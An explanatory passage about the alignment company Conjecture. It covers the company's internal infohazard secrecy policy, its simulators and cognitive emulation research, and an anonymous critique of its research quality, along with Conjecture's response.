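In late 2021, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company in London. It had about $10 million, mostly from venture capitalists. Like MIRI, it restricted what its researchers could share.

Under Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), every project was classed as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while staff could share a private one with particular groups, such as another safety organisation. Leahy had access to everything. A new project was secret by default if it could conceivably help to advance AI capabilities. Researchers could tell colleagues only that they were working on something secret. Jessica Taylor recalled MIRI forbidding even that in 2017.

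Conjecture justified these barriers between colleagues with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21%, and if each has a 99% chance, it is 74%. The calculation assumes that one person's chance of leaking doesn't depend on anyone else's, but it shows why a secret is much harder to keep in a large group.

Conjecture's policy was meant to avoid speeding up AGI. Unlike Soares, Conjecture did not expect privacy to help its researchers think better. It acknowledged that secrecy can hurt productivity and that asking lots of people about your work "helps a lot". It also wrote that "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food", meaning that almost all their value comes from sharing them. Conjecture accepted these drawbacks for the sake of safety, so even a clear success or failure would not have tested Soares's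 claim about focus.

Conjecture still published a good deal. Its best-known work described language models as simulators, systems that can imitate many characters or processes depending on the text they receive. In November 2022, Conjecture admitted in *A retrospective after 8 months of work* that experienced researchers had not found this description helpful. It thought that its progress had been much slower than expected, and that it would have learned more from short bursts of research than from spending months on a single large output. Ben Pace replied to the version that Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) posted on the Alignment Forum, and praised them for distinguishing work they were pleased to have released from progress on alignment.

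Conjecture then turned to what it called cognitive emulation, an attempt to build AI systems that have limited abilities and reason in human-like ways. It withheld many of the details under its policy.

The following year, an AI safety researcher and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community anonymously published a long critique of Conjecture in their series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They thought that all of Conjecture's public research fell below the standard of one workshop paper, and that it often relied on selected examples and left its assumptions unclear. They wanted Conjecture to publish less readily and have colleagues review work first, but also to share more detail on cognitive emulation, if necessary only with a few trusted safety researchers. They worried that the barriers between projects would stop staff from evaluating the company's strategy,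 since only Leahy could see all of it.

Conjecture thought it had put too much effort into making its posts readable and polished, while the critics found many of them hard to understand. The company had one of the strictest secrecy policies in AI, but writing for outsiders evidently remained a burden, because the policy relieved researchers of it only on the projects they kept private.

Conjecture called the critique a hit piece and refused to answer it point by point. It agreed that its research output had been weak, but said it had already admitted this and that the critics were judging strategies it had since abandoned. It also said it had discussed its plans in 2022 with about 15 people who advised a major funder, which it considered a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had received. The critics replied that more than 90% of their post came from public information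 and their own views.

One reader defended Conjecture by arguing that a group looking for rare, large successes will usually have little to show early on. Another asked how funders could choose between such groups without looking at results. The critics agreed that promising researchers should have time to explore, but thought $10 million and a team of about 20 was a lot to commit to speculative research. Open Philanthropy had faced the same difficulty with MIRI on a larger budget.

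Conjecture's weak results are poor evidence about secrecy because so much else could explain them. Its leaders had little experience of alignment research, and it grew from four people to at least 22 in little more than a year. The critics said that about a third of the staff were working on products by mid-2023, and they expected pressure to please investors to pull the company further from safety. Conjecture had less reason than a university to care about journals, but it had to justify itself to investors who wanted a profit.

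The critics thought Redwood Research had done better work, although it too had mostly hired people without experience of machine-learning research. They blamed Conjecture's inexperience and rapid growth more than its secrecy. Their harshest judgements also concerned work they could read, which Conjecture had published despite its policy.
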